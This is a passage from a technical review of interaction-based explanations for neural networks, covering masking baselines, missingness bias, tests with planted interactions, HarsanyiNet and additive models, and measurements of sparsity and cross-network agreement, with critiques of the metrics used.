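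Effects below the threshold can add up, as in the sine example of the previous section. How much they matter depends on their signs. Suppose an input has ten variables, the largest effect is 1, and 50 of the 1,023 AND interactions exceed a threshold of 0.05. If the other 973 each had a size of 0.01 and were all positive, they would add up to 9.7, almost ten times the largest effect. With random signs, their sum would typically have a size of about 0.3.

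This error tends to be greatest on the full input, where all 973 are active. When only five variables are present, at most 31 interactions can be active in total. The average error over all masked inputs can therefore be low even if the explanation fits poorly on the input the user asked about.

Ren, Li and colleagues do not use a simple cut-off. They remove one interaction at a time, always choosing the one whose removal increases the squared error over all masked inputs the least. They leave the remaining effects unchanged, because refitted effects would no longer be Harsanyi dividends. To measure how much the retained set Ω explains, they use the ratio

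$$R_\Omega=\frac{\sum_{S\in\Omega}|I(S)|}{\sum_{S\in\Omega}|I(S)|+\big|v(N)-\sum_{S\in\Omega}I(S)\big|}$$

This ratio can overstate the explanation's accuracy when effects cancel. Suppose the retained effects are +10 and −9, and the true output is 2. The explanation then gives an output of 1, half the true value, but the ratio is 19/20, or 95%. The error on the full input, as a share of the change in output, would be easier to interpret.

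Zhang and colleagues add a constant to the retained effects before they measure the fit. The constant equals the average error over all masked inputs and makes up for part of what the dropped interactions contributed. It improves the fit, but it isn't tied to any word or patch, so it doesn't help explain the input.

Studies combine these choices in different ways:

| Study | Variables | Baseline | Output | Salient if larger than |
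|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 8 to 10 words or image patches | For text, a special token | Log odds, or logit for digits | 5% of the largest effect |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ten random image patches, or words | Mean colour or a mask token | Log odds | 2% of the average change in output |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten active blocks, ten words or phrases, or nine parts of an object | Fixed vector, or the object's centre | Log odds | 2% of the average change in output |

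A difference in the number of salient interactions between two of these studies may therefore reflect the settings rather than the networks.

### Masked inputs as unfamiliar inputs

All these steps also depend on how the network treats unfamiliar inputs. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied the effect of blacking out square patches of photographs. As more patches were blacked out, the image classifier ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image masked, its predictions had little to do with the original picture.

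This made explanations unreliable. Jain and colleagues applied LIME to the same images with eight different baseline colours. For ResNet-50, LIME's top-ranked patches for different colours agreed little more than randomly chosen patches did. When the researchers blacked out the top-ranked patches, the prediction changed about equally soon whether the ranking came from LIME's explanation of ResNet-50, an explanation of a different network, or a random list.

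Interactions can also reflect such artefacts. Suppose two patches don't matter to a classifier, but masking both creates a black line that lowers its output by 1. The AND interactions are then +1 for each patch and −1 for the pair. An OR interaction looks even more convincing, because it describes the output with a single effect of +1 that appears whenever at least one patch is present. A reader would conclude that either patch is evidence for the class, although the effect comes entirely from the masking.

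Leaving part of the input unmasked reduces this risk. When Zhang and colleagues select ten of 25 blocks, masking never covers more than 40% of the feature map, and only 176 of the 1,024 masked inputs have more than a quarter covered. The comparison with Jain and colleagues is rough, because Zhang and colleagues replace internal features rather than pixels. Still, it shows that selecting fewer variables keeps the inputs more familiar but explains less of what the network does.

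### Better ways to represent absence

One approach is to fill the gap with realistic content and average the output over several plausible replacements. This makes the inputs look more natural but changes what the explanation means. If the surrounding words make "bad" easy to guess, the replacements will often restore it, so masking it will seem to have little effect. A variable that the network ignores can also be assigned an effect because it helps predict another variable's value. In the comparison by Ren, Zhou and colleagues, replacements that fitted the unmasked parts did better than blurring on both datasets but still left a ratio of about 0.4.

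Some networks can process an input with parts missing. A vision transformer treats an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues removed the patches they wanted to mask, which avoided having to choose a baseline colour. The network usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. ResNet-50 cannot process an image with holes. Retraining it on images with half the patches blacked out made its predictions much more stable, but the explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the original.

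Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network unchanged and correct its outputs. They found the same problem in medicine. A classifier that correctly detected a brain tumour switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs. Their correction multiplies the class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each:

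$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

W and b are chosen so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the network's prediction on the intact input. This correction reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables. On the brain scans, it also improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations.

However, the training target is questionable because it is the original prediction even when masking has hidden the tumour. When evidence is missing, it may sometimes be reasonable for the network to change how often it predicts "healthy". The correction may also do little for interactions. If a two-class network produces a single log-odds score, the correction multiplies that score by one number and adds another. This multiplies every AND interaction by the same factor, so a threshold relative to the largest effect selects the same interactions as before. Sridhar and colleagues recommend separate corrections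 for different amounts of masking, which could change the selection. But if these corrections differ only in the added constant, they change all interactions containing the same number of variables by the same amount.

Training with masks from the beginning addresses the cause. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B to fill in words that had been replaced by a mask token. The share of masked words varied, so the model learned from both lightly and heavily masked text. They call an explanation valid only if the model was trained on the kind of altered inputs that the explanation uses. By this standard, masking words is valid for Steerling-8B, but using zeros, random words or arbitrary masks is usually not valid for an ordinary language model.

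A model trained to restore masked words learns to guess what they were, so even a familiar mask does not necessarily represent a word's absence. If "not" is masked in "not bad film", the output probably reflects all the words that often appear before "bad film", possibly including "not" itself. An interaction would then measure the effect of knowing which word is there, as with realistic replacements, rather than the effect of removing it. Madsen and colleagues use the mask to score individual words, but it could also be used to compute interactions.

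### Replies from the proponents

Ren, Zhou and colleagues argue that a baseline that looks strange to people need not produce strange features inside a network. They judge a baseline by whether it removes existing interactions without creating new ones, and they report that white noise triggered far fewer salient interactions than normal images did. The vision transformer tested by Jain and colleagues supports the general point, because its predictions on incomplete images remained sensible without retraining on such images. Researchers therefore have to check each network to see whether masking causes problems.

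But a small number of interactions is not a reliable sign that masking works. Suppose a classifier labels any image with a black patch "crossword puzzle". For the true class, its output is 5 on the full image and 0 on every masked one. A single AND interaction among all ten patches then describes the whole table. This explanation is as sparse as possible, but it shows only how the network reacts to black squares. The training method of Ren, Zhou and colleagues would favour such a baseline, because it penalizes only low-order interactions. Ren, Li and colleagues limit how far the baseline can be from the mean, which gives some protection if the mean itself is a suitable baseline.

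Zhang and colleagues also reply that averaging over the many inputs with the same number of masked variables should smooth out odd outputs. This helps justify their assumptions of monotonicity and smoothness, which concern only such averages. But individual interactions are computed by adding and subtracting outputs, not averaging them, so odd outputs can still distort them.

Chen and colleagues suggest comparing networks, treating interactions that appear in only one network as possible artefacts and shared ones as more faithful. This can filter out the peculiarities of a single training run, but two networks may both misclassify black squares as a crossword puzzle. Repeating the analysis with grey or blurred patches would better test for this kind of error, because an effect caused by black squares should then change or disappear.

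## Experiments in which the right interactions are known

Changing the baseline can expose artefacts of masking, but it can't show that the remaining interactions are correct. Exact matching can't show this either, because it holds for any table of outputs. The true interactions of an ordinary network are unknown, so researchers have also tested the method on cases where they know what it should find. They have written functions with chosen interactions, trained networks on deliberately flawed data, and designed networks whose internal units are interactions.

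### Functions with planted interactions

Ren, Li and colleagues generated 100 functions by adding up products of variables that are either 0 or 1. A small example is

$$y=x_1x_3+x_3x_4x_5+x_4x_6$$

A product of such variables is 1 only if all of them are 1, so each term is an AND relation. Suppose all six variables are 1 and the baseline value is 0. The output v(S) is then the number of terms whose variables are all present. For x₁ and x₃, the AND formula gives

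$$I(\{x_1,x_3\})=v(x_1,x_3)-v(x_1)-v(x_3)+v(\varnothing)=1-0-0+0=1$$

The other two planted sets also have an effect of 1. The set of x₁, x₃, x₄ and x₅ contains two of the planted terms but was not itself planted. Its output is 2, the outputs on its triples add up to 3, and those on its pairs add up to 1, so its effect is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. All 60 unplanted sets have an effect of zero. If x₃ were 0 in the input, which is its baseline value, only the interaction between x₄ and x₆ would remain.

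The functions in the test had ten variables and 10 to 100 terms, and Ren, Li and colleagues drew 200 random inputs for each. If an input had m planted sets, they took the m interactions with the largest absolute effects and calculated the overlap:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|\text{planted}\cap\text{top }m|}{|\text{planted}\cup\text{top }m|}$$

They repeated the test on functions with less regular terms and on trained networks.

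| Source of the outputs | AND interactions | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index, up to pairs | Shapley-Taylor index, up to triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of products | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Functions with sigmoid terms | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Five-layer networks trained on AND-OR rules | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| The same design with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

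The score of 1.00 on sums of products was guaranteed. Such a function is already a list of AND effects, and only one such list fits a given table of outputs, so the formula must return it. The result tests the code rather than the theory. The same is true of a further test on functions with coefficients, such as 3x₁ − 2x₂x₃, where the sizes of the effects also matched perfectly.

The low scores of the other indices need similar caution. On the small example, the Shapley interaction index ranks the three planted sets first, with a score of 1 each. But if we add a fourth term, x₂x₃, the variable x₃ alone receives half of each of two pairs and a third of the triple, for a score of 4/3. It then replaces one planted set in the top four, so the overlap falls to 3/5. This isn't a mistake, because the index is meant to pass effects down to smaller sets. The Shapley-Taylor index cannot list a triple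 when its size limit is two. With a limit of ten, it would equal the AND interactions and also score 1.00.

The functions with sigmoid terms are a slightly harder test. One of them contains sigmoid(5x₄x₅ − 5x₆ − 2.5), where the sigmoid maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This term exceeds 0.5 only if x₄ and x₅ are 1 and x₆ is 0, so Ren, Li and colleagues treat it as a single AND relation. This is only approximately right, because the term also contains smaller effects. If absence means 0 for x₄ and x₅ and 1 for x₆, the three variables have a joint effect of about 0.77, while x₆ alone and the pair x₄ and x₅ each have an effect of about 0.08. The ranking is robust to such small deviations. No variable appears in both terms of this example, which may explain why the Shapley interaction index did almost as well on these functions.

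### Networks trained on planted rules

For the tests on networks, Ren, Li and colleagues wrote ten rules that combine AND and OR. One rule outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both positive, if x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all positive, or if x₃ and x₅ are both positive. They labelled 100,000 random inputs of eight variables according to each rule and trained two networks on them. They counted an AND relation as planted in an input if all its variables exceeded 0.5.

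The overlaps of 0.97 and 0.98 are more informative than the perfect scores, because nothing forced these networks to behave like a sum of AND effects. A random choice among the 255 possible sets would almost never be right. However, nobody knows whether the networks learned exactly the planted rules. Ren, Li and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as the reason the overlaps are 2% to 3% short of perfect. An error in the method would also lower the overlap, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

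The planted list may be part of the problem. Suppose an input satisfies the rule in two ways, through the pair x₁, x₂ and through the pair x₃, x₅. The output is 1 if either or both pairs are present, so its AND interactions are +1 for each pair and −1 for the four variables together. The planted list contains only the pairs, so a network that had learned the rule perfectly could still get a low score.

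Few inputs contain more than one planted set. If the random values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 80% of inputs contain no planted set under this rule, and 89% of the rest contain exactly one. For an input with one planted set, the method only has to rank that set first. The high averages are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on inputs with several planted sets.

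### Wrong labels and noisy inputs

Li and Zhang altered the training data instead, so that they knew how the interactions ought to change. As described earlier, they gave random labels to some of the wireless-signal data, and the networks' interactions became less transferable and less consistent in direction. They measured transferability with a dictionary D_k, which contains the k sets that are most often salient for inputs of one category. If Ω_x is the set of salient interactions on input x, the average share that the dictionary covers is

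$$\rho(k)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|D_k\cap\Omega_x|}{|\Omega_x|}\right]$$

For consistency of sign, they counted the inputs on which a set S had a salient positive effect, m⁺, and those on which it had a salient negative one, m⁻:

$$\beta(S)=\frac{\max(m^+,m^-)}{m^++m^-}$$

This is 1 if the interaction always pushes the output in the same direction. The average over all sets gives more weight to sets that are salient more often.

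In a second experiment, Li and Zhang kept the labels and replaced each input x with (1 − δ)x + δε, where ε is random noise and δ sets its strength. Transferability was usually low for networks trained on noisy inputs, and consistency fell as δ increased.

Coverage can fall because a network has more salient interactions, even if the same ones recur on every input. For example, a dictionary of 50 sets can cover at most half of an input's interactions if 100 are salient. Consistency tends to be high for interactions that are salient on few inputs. An interaction that is salient on only one input scores 1 whatever its sign, and random signs on two inputs give an average of 0.75. If noise makes interactions salient on fewer inputs, the true loss of consistency may be larger than the measured one.

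Checking accuracy on a small set of carefully labelled inputs would be a simpler way to detect bad labels. Shapley values might also become less consistent, since they are weighted sums of interactions. The experiments show that interactions change when the data is damaged, but not that they are the best way to detect the damage.

### A colour shortcut

A shortcut is harder to detect because it can improve accuracy. Li and Zhang trained image networks to distinguish birds from pieces of the background around them. They made a second version of the dataset in which the birds were blue and the backgrounds red, so colour alone was enough to tell them apart. Accuracy rose from about 96% to 100%.

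They divided 20 bird images into eight parts, such as the head, wing and tail. For each image, they measured the share of the salient interactions' total absolute effect that came from interactions among several parts. This share was usually lower for networks trained on the coloured images than for networks trained on the originals, probably because the networks trained on the coloured images added up the evidence from each blue part separately and no longer needed combinations of parts.

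A low share does not prove that a network uses a shortcut, because the share would also be low for a legitimate task in which each variable contributes independently. Some colour shortcuts also leave the share high. Suppose a network's output rises by a fixed amount if at least one of the eight parts is blue. Expressing this OR relation takes 255 AND interactions of equal size. Of these, 247 involve several parts, so the share would be 97%.

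Li and Zhang could interpret the change because they had comparison networks trained without the shortcut. An investigator who suspects an unknown shortcut usually has no such network, but might still use the interactions to decide what to test, for example by recolouring a bird and running the network again.

### A task expected to defeat sparsity

Parity cannot be expressed with only a few AND interactions, so a network that learns it should have many salient ones. For the parity network described earlier, Ren, Gao and colleagues reported the exponent p but not the number of salient interactions. The high p supports their theory but does not directly show that the network had many salient interactions.

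The network could have reached perfect accuracy on its 1,000 training sequences by memorising them, so that accuracy does not show that it learned parity either. Only 1,024 sequences of ten binary digits exist, and 1,000 random draws would include about 62% of them. If 0 is the baseline value, masking an input of ten ones in every possible way produces all 1,024 sequences, and more than a third of them would be new to the network.

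Even a direct count of interactions could mislead, because with a baseline of 0, masking a digit that is already 0 changes nothing. A sequence with five ones therefore has at most 31 non-zero interactions, even if the network computes parity perfectly. OPT-1.3B had about that many salient interactions on passages with ten input variables, so the parity network would look just as sparse, even though every set of ones in the sequence would have an interaction. A fair test of parity should use inputs on which every variable differs from its baseline value.

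### HarsanyiNet

A researcher can design a network whose interactions are visible, rather than guess what a trained network learned. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) does this by making each hidden unit an AND relation. A unit in the first layer is connected to a few input variables, and a unit in a later layer to a few earlier units. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of the values it receives, or zero if that sum is negative or any of those values is zero.

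An input variable at its baseline value enters the network as zero. Masking it therefore switches off every first-layer unit connected to it, then every unit connected to those, and so on. Each unit u thus has a set R_u of input variables that must all be present for it to be active, and no other variable affects it. The output is a weighted sum of all the units:

$$v(x)=\sum_u w_u z_u(x)$$

Here z_u is the unit's value and w_u its weight in the output. The interaction of a set S is the sum of w_u z_u over the units for which R_u = S. For example, a unit for "not" and "bad" with a value of 2 and a weight of 3 would contribute an interaction of 6. The Shapley values follow from the same run of the network:

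$$\varphi_i=\sum_{u:\,i\in R_u}\frac{w_u z_u(x)}{|R_u|}$$

Chen and colleagues compared these values with Shapley values computed from all masked inputs. For images, they masked only 12 selected variables. The errors were between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error. On a census dataset, two fast approximations had larger errors, 0.70 for DeepSHAP and 0.27 for FastSHAP. Sampling methods usually needed thousands of runs to get reasonably accurate values.

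HarsanyiNet classified 99.16% of handwritten digits correctly and 89.34% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. An earlier network with exact Shapley values, which could combine only a few variables at a time, reached 40.18% and 20.48%. So a network made of AND relations can perform reasonably well, at least on these simple tasks.

The network's sparsity is built into its design, however, so it doesn't show that learning produces sparse interactions. The version for tables has 300 units and so at most 300 interactions, even though the 12 census variables form 4,095 possible sets. In the main image version, all channels at one location share the same set of variables, which leaves at most 2,560 interactions among 256 locations. These locations are in the output of an ordinary convolutional layer, not in the original image, and the interactions do not explain what that layer does.

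Several units can also have the same set of variables. If one contributes +5 and another −5, their interaction is zero although both are active. So even in this network, the AND interactions computed from masked inputs may not reveal every unit.

### Additive models with known interactions

Any-order neural additive models show their interactions in another way. They add up the outputs of small networks, each of which receives only a few input variables:

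$$F(x)=b+\sum_{T\in\mathcal H} f_T(x_T)$$

Here b is a constant, 𝓗 is the list of sets that have their own small network, and f_T is the network for the set T. In a first-order model, every network receives a single variable. A second-order model also has networks for pairs, so its AND interactions among three or more variables are all zero. With 12 input variables, a second-order model has at most 78 non-zero AND interactions out of 4,095 possible ones, whatever the baseline.

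*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies how to obtain guaranteed explanations from these models. It calls a set of variables sufficient if keeping them fixed guarantees the same predicted class, however the others vary within a chosen distance of the input. For a loan decision, income and debt might form a sufficient set. The full set of variables is always sufficient, so the useful explanation is the smallest sufficient set.

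Exact matching with AND interactions gives the numerical output when each variable is at its actual or baseline value. A sufficient set does not specify the size of the output, but its guarantee covers every value in a continuous range.

In a first-order model, the smallest sufficient set is easy to find once we know how much each variable could lower the score. Suppose the score is 5, any score of at least zero means approval, and three variables could lower the score by up to 1, 2 and 6. If the first two vary, the score falls by at most 3 and stays positive. If the third varies, the score could fall by 6, to below zero, so the smallest sufficient set contains only the third variable.

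When variables interact, their effects no longer add up this way. Two variables might each lower the score by 1 when varied alone, but by 10 when varied together. The search then has to consider different sets of variables to keep fixed and, for each set, the worst combination of values for the other variables. Refaeli and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient set can be as hard as for unrestricted networks, even if each small network receives at most a fixed number of variables. First-order models need only a linear number of checks by a network verifier. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial number is always enough for models with interactions, and each check can also be hard.

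They offer two ways around this. One is a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which each small network may assume a different value for a variable it shares with others. In their example, two networks share x₂ and contribute −2 and 3 when it is 0, or 3 and −2 when it is 1. The score is 1 either way, so an explanation doesn't need to fix x₂. The stricter definition rejects an explanation that leaves x₂ free, because it lets the first network assume x₂ is 0 while the second assumes it is 1, which gives the impossible combination of −2 and −2. Any explanation that meets the stricter definition is sufficient, but it may keep more variables than necessary.

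The other way is to limit which variables interact. If the variables fall into small groups with no interactions between them, the algorithm can analyse each group separately and still find the smallest sufficient set for the whole model. Refaeli and colleagues compared this approach with two greedy methods, which start with all variables and release them one at a time. The group-based approach produced smaller explanations on average on all nine tabular datasets and was the fastest on seven. For a credit dataset called HELOC, its explanations contained 21% of the variables on average, compared with 55% and 62% for the greedy methods. Each of its explanations for HELOC still took about 12 minutes to compute.

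Larger interactions made the models more accurate but harder to explain. On bicycle rental data, accuracy rose from 0.916 with interactions between pairs of variables to 0.930 with interactions among up to four. The algorithm solved every case for pairs and triples, but had much more difficulty with sets of four because the groups of connected variables were larger.

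## Measurements on trained networks with about ten input variables

Networks trained for ordinary tasks have no known list of correct interactions to compare against. Researchers can still count the salient interactions, check how well the largest ones reproduce the outputs, and see whether the same ones recur on other inputs and in other networks. The August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues reports the broadest set of these measurements.

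| Type of network | Networks | Inputs | Variables per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet | 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category | 10 |
| Language models | Qwen2.5, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | 100 sentences on subjects such as trade and public health | 10 |
| Classifier of three-dimensional objects | PointNet | 100 motorbike shapes, each a cloud of points | 9 |

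### Few salient interactions and a close fit

Ten variables allow 1,023 AND interactions and as many OR interactions. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across networks. This number was fairly stable across model sizes, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that sparsity does not result from model size. All the language models they tested are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

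They then kept only the 100 interactions with the largest absolute effects on each input, added one constant, and compared the resulting sums with the network's outputs on all masked inputs. Their measure of fit is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_x\sum_{S}\big(v_x(S)-h_x(S)\big)^2}{\sum_x\sum_{S}\big(v_x(S)-\bar v_x\big)^2}$$

where v_x(S) is the network's output on input x when only the variables in S are present, h_x(S) is the output according to the 100 interactions, and v̄_x is the network's average output over all masked versions of x. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for an explanation that gives only the average. The result was 0.997, give or take 0.002 between networks, which means that the typical error was about 5% of the standard deviation of the outputs.

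The fit used all 100 retained interactions, including some that were not salient. About 90 of the 100 were below the threshold for salience for the network with an average of 10.2 salient interactions, and about 20 were below it for the network with the most. The result therefore doesn't show that the salient interactions alone would fit as well.

The fit also measures compression rather than prediction, because Zhang and colleagues calculated the interactions from the same 1,024 outputs that they then reproduced. Replacing 1,024 numbers with 101 and losing so little accuracy is still an achievement, since random numbers could not be compressed this way. A test of prediction would have to leave some masked inputs out of the calculation, as the studies of longer inputs in the next section do.

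R² is also a weak measure of accuracy on the full input, which is only one of the 1,024. Suppose that each of ten words adds 1 to the output, and that all ten together add another 3. An explanation that lists the ten single-word effects but omits the joint effect has an R² of 0.997, yet it gives 10 for the full input, where the network's output is 13. The method would not miss an interaction this large, because it would be among the 100 largest. But many small omitted effects could still add up to a large error, as in the earlier sine example.

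### What the fit should be compared with

A much simpler model, with only single-variable and pairwise terms, might fit almost as well. For ten variables, it has a constant and 55 other terms, 10 for single variables and 45 for pairs. An experimenter can fit it by least squares without first searching for the largest effects.

Such a model can fit well even when the network relies on larger combinations. Suppose again that each of ten words adds 1 to the output, and that three of them add another 3 when all three are present. The order-two model has no term for the triple, but its single-word and pair terms account for most of the effect, and its R² is 0.97. If the three-word interaction were the only effect, R² would still be 0.86. So an R² of 0.997 is evidence for larger combinations only to the extent that it exceeds the R² of an order-two model on the same outputs.

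The second useful comparison is with an untrained network. Unlike a table of random numbers, its outputs still depend on the input in a regular way, and masking one image block may change the output by a similar amount whatever else is present. If so, the untrained network would also have few salient interactions, and learning would not be the cause. Running the same analysis on randomly initialised networks of each size would show whether this happens.

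The main text of the August study gives neither comparison. Ren, Li and colleagues did compare AND interactions with the Shapley-Taylor index up to pairs, but that index divides effects by a fixed rule rather than by finding the best fit. Faith-Shap, which uses weighted least squares, would be closer to the order-two model described here.

### Earlier counts and what the interactions look like

The August figures broadly agree with older ones. In 2023, Li and Zhang gave one of the first reports to cover many kinds of data, using networks trained on board positions, wireless signals, digits, faces and three-dimensional objects.

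| Study | Networks | Salient interactions per input |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang | Small networks for tables, images and three-dimensional objects | About 20 to 80 |
| Lou and colleagues | Language models | 50 to 150 |
| *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* | Several networks and tasks | Typically no more than 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Image, language and three-dimensional object networks | Averages of 10.2 to 79.1 |

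The figure of 50 in the third row is an average per input, because the study pooled the interactions from 100 inputs and found at most about 5,000 with noticeable strength. A few inputs could account for many of these interactions. The other studies use different thresholds, so the rows can't be used to rank the networks.

Some individual interactions are easy to understand. A network trained on film reviews classified the sentence "It is not too fast and not too slow" as positive. In Li and Zhang's analysis, the word "too" had an effect of −3.33, while the two pairings of "not" with "too" had effects of 6.49 and 4.87. This is the same pattern as in the invented "not bad" example.

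Other results are harder to interpret. Li and Zhang also gave the language model OPT-1.3B the beginning of a sentence about diabetes and "how the body uses and stores", and explained its score for the next word, "glucoses". The strongest effects were 3.10 for "Diabetes", 3.08 for "body" and "stores" together, and 2.62 for "affects", "and" and "stores". The first two make sense, but the third is not an ordinary phrase. "Diabetes", "body" and "stores" together had an effect of −2.01. This negative effect probably corrects for double counting, because the subject and the verb phrase give overlapping evidence for "glucoses". It does not mean that the three words together are evidence against "glucoses".

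### Transfer from one input to another

If interactions reflect something a network has learned about motorbikes, the same ones should be salient on many motorbikes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the dictionary method described earlier. For PointNet on motorbikes from the ShapeNet collection, a dictionary of 100 interactions covered 68.7% of an input's salient interactions on average. For a ResNet-50 that detects eyeglasses in the CelebA collection of faces, a dictionary of the same size covered 83.0% on average.

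Both tests used nine variables, such as the forehead and the left eye, or the seat and the front wheel. Nine variables allow 1,022 AND and OR interactions, so a random dictionary of 100 would cover about 10%, far less than the measured coverage.

A random dictionary is a weak baseline, however. Nine parts form 9 single-part sets and 36 pairs. Each set can be an AND or an OR interaction, which gives 90 interactions, so a dictionary of 100 has room for all of them. If most salient interactions involve only one or two parts, these 90 would include most of them for any category, even one the network has never seen. Comparing against a dictionary made from single parts and pairs, or from a different category, would be a harder test.

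Li and Zhang first reported this kind of transfer in 2023. On most of their datasets, a dictionary of 30 to 100 interactions covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions when the threshold was 10% of the largest effect. At the usual 5% threshold, the dictionary had to contain 40 to 150. Their face and motorbike tests used the same parts and numbers of inputs as the August 2026 tests, so the newer results extend the older ones to another network more than to new kinds of data.

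In one of the 2023 tests, the choice of inputs made transfer more likely. The tic-tac-toe network judged whether player X had won, and Li and Zhang analysed only boards on which X had completed the middle row. A network that recognises wins would have to respond to those three squares on every such board, so the transfer confirms that the method finds this pattern but is weak evidence of transfer more generally.

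The dictionary method also requires variables that correspond across inputs. The left eye in one face corresponds to the left eye in another, but the third word of one sentence has no counterpart in the next. The coverage figures therefore apply to tables, digits, faces and objects with labelled parts, but not to ordinary text. Li and Zhang also divided faces automatically into patches of similar pixels. The interactions were still sparse, and some corresponded to recognisable features such as both eyes or half a face. Because the patches differ from picture to picture, they gave examples of interactions recurring across pictures instead of calculating a coverage figure.

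An interaction's effect should also have the same direction across inputs. On motorbikes, the light, front wheel and middle frame together raised PointNet's score in all five examples shown, while the handle, front wheel and front frame together usually lowered it. On the consistency measure introduced earlier, Li and Zhang's weighted average was usually above 0.8. For an interaction that is salient on ten inputs, random signs would give an average of 0.62, because one direction usually gets a majority by chance. A value of 0.8 means that the effect has the same direction on eight of the ten inputs. This is clearly better than chance, but the same parts have the opposite effect on the other two.

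### Agreement between networks trained for the same task

Two networks with different starting weights can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Li and Zhang measured how many of one network's salient interactions were also salient in another network on the same input. If Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the two sets of salient interactions, the overlap is

$$\gamma=\frac{|\Omega_1\cap\Omega_2|}{|\Omega_1|}$$

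It ranged from about 0.5 to 0.95, compared with less than 0.05 for most pairs of random sets of the same sizes. The range is wide because Li and Zhang varied the first network's threshold from 5% to 30% of its largest effect but kept the second network's at 5%. The table gives the results for networks that distinguish the digit 3 from other digits. Adversarial training means training on inputs altered to cause mistakes.

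| Pair of networks | Threshold 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, normal training | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| VGG-13, adversarial training | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, normal training | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

At equal thresholds, then, about 60% of the salient interactions in one normally trained network are also salient in the other. The figure of 0.95 is instead the share of one network's strongest interactions that have at least a modest effect in the other.

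The random sets are again a weak baseline, because most possible sets contain four or more variables. Suppose two networks with ten variables each have 30 salient AND interactions, all involving one or two variables. There are only 55 such sets, so two random choices of 30 would share 55% of their sets on average. A fair baseline would draw random sets of the same sizes as the salient ones.

Ren, Li and colleagues obtained much lower numbers with a measure that takes strength into account. For networks with effects I₁(S) and I₂(S), it is

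$$J=\frac{\sum_{S}\min\big(|I_1(S)|,|I_2(S)|\big)}{\sum_{S}\max\big(|I_1(S)|,|I_2(S)|\big)}$$

J is 1 if every effect has the same size in both networks. J was roughly 0.25 to 0.40 between pairs of normally trained five-layer networks on three tabular datasets. Adversarial training raised it to between 0.45 and 0.63.

These results and those of Li and Zhang come from different tasks, but both could hold for a single pair of networks that agree on which interactions matter most and disagree on how much each one matters. Suppose each network has 50 salient interactions and they share 30, so the overlap γ is 60%. Half of the shared interactions have strength 2 in the first network and 1 in the second, and the other half the reverse. Each network's remaining 20 have strength 1 in that network and 0 in the other. Summed over all interactions, the smaller of the two strengths comes to 30 and the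 larger to 100, so J is only 0.30. The first network's 15 interactions of strength 2 are all salient in the second, so γ rises to 100% if we keep only those.

J is hard to interpret without a chance level. Two tables of independent, normally distributed random numbers would give a J of about 0.41, which is higher than the figures for normally trained networks. This value is high because J ignores signs and most random effects of the same order have comparable sizes. Two unrelated lists with 50 equal effects each among 1,024 sets would give a J of about 0.025. Trained networks have a few large effects and many small ones, so their chance level lies between these two values. Ren, Li and colleagues could estimate it by shuffling one network's effects among sets of the same order and recalculating J.

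Interactions among many variables contribute less to agreement, partly because they are unstable. Li and Zhang changed the pixels of digit images by up to a quarter of the brightness range to mislead a VGG-16 network, then measured how much the interactions changed relative to their original strength. The change was 0.81 times the original strength for single parts, 2.45 times for sets of three and 14.89 times for sets of six. Interactions that change this much when the image is altered probably also change a lot when the network is retrained.

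### Searching for interactions that networks share

The joint method of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, searches for interactions that networks share, and it found more of them in two BERT models than separate analyses did. The separate analyses still had 16 of their top 50 interactions in common, far more than the one or two expected if each 50 were chosen at random from about 2,000 AND and OR interactions. Repeated analyses of a single BERT model also differed widely, so disagreement between two networks may come from the search rather than the networks. Studies of agreement between networks therefore need to report how closely repeated analyses of each network agree.

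One part of the joint method handles this problem reasonably. The split of each output between AND and OR is partly arbitrary, so Chen and colleagues give the networks a common split and allow each one only a limited departure from it, which makes their interactions easier to compare. The main penalty goes further. It applies only to the strongest version of each interaction, so it favors descriptions in which both networks have the interaction. When Chen and colleagues increased the weight of the ordinary penalty on all effects, agreement fell while sparsity hardly changed, so the amount of agreement depends on a setting that the researcher chooses.

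Chen and colleagues applied the method to three pairs of networks: the two BERT models, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and two image classifiers with different designs, ResNet-20 and VGG-16. In all three pairs, the networks were more likely to share interactions among a few variables than among many. The two image classifiers agreed so well that Chen and colleagues suggest good networks may converge on a set of "ultimate interactions" for a task. Both classifiers recognised the digit 3 with 100% accuracy, and such an easy task may have few good solutions.

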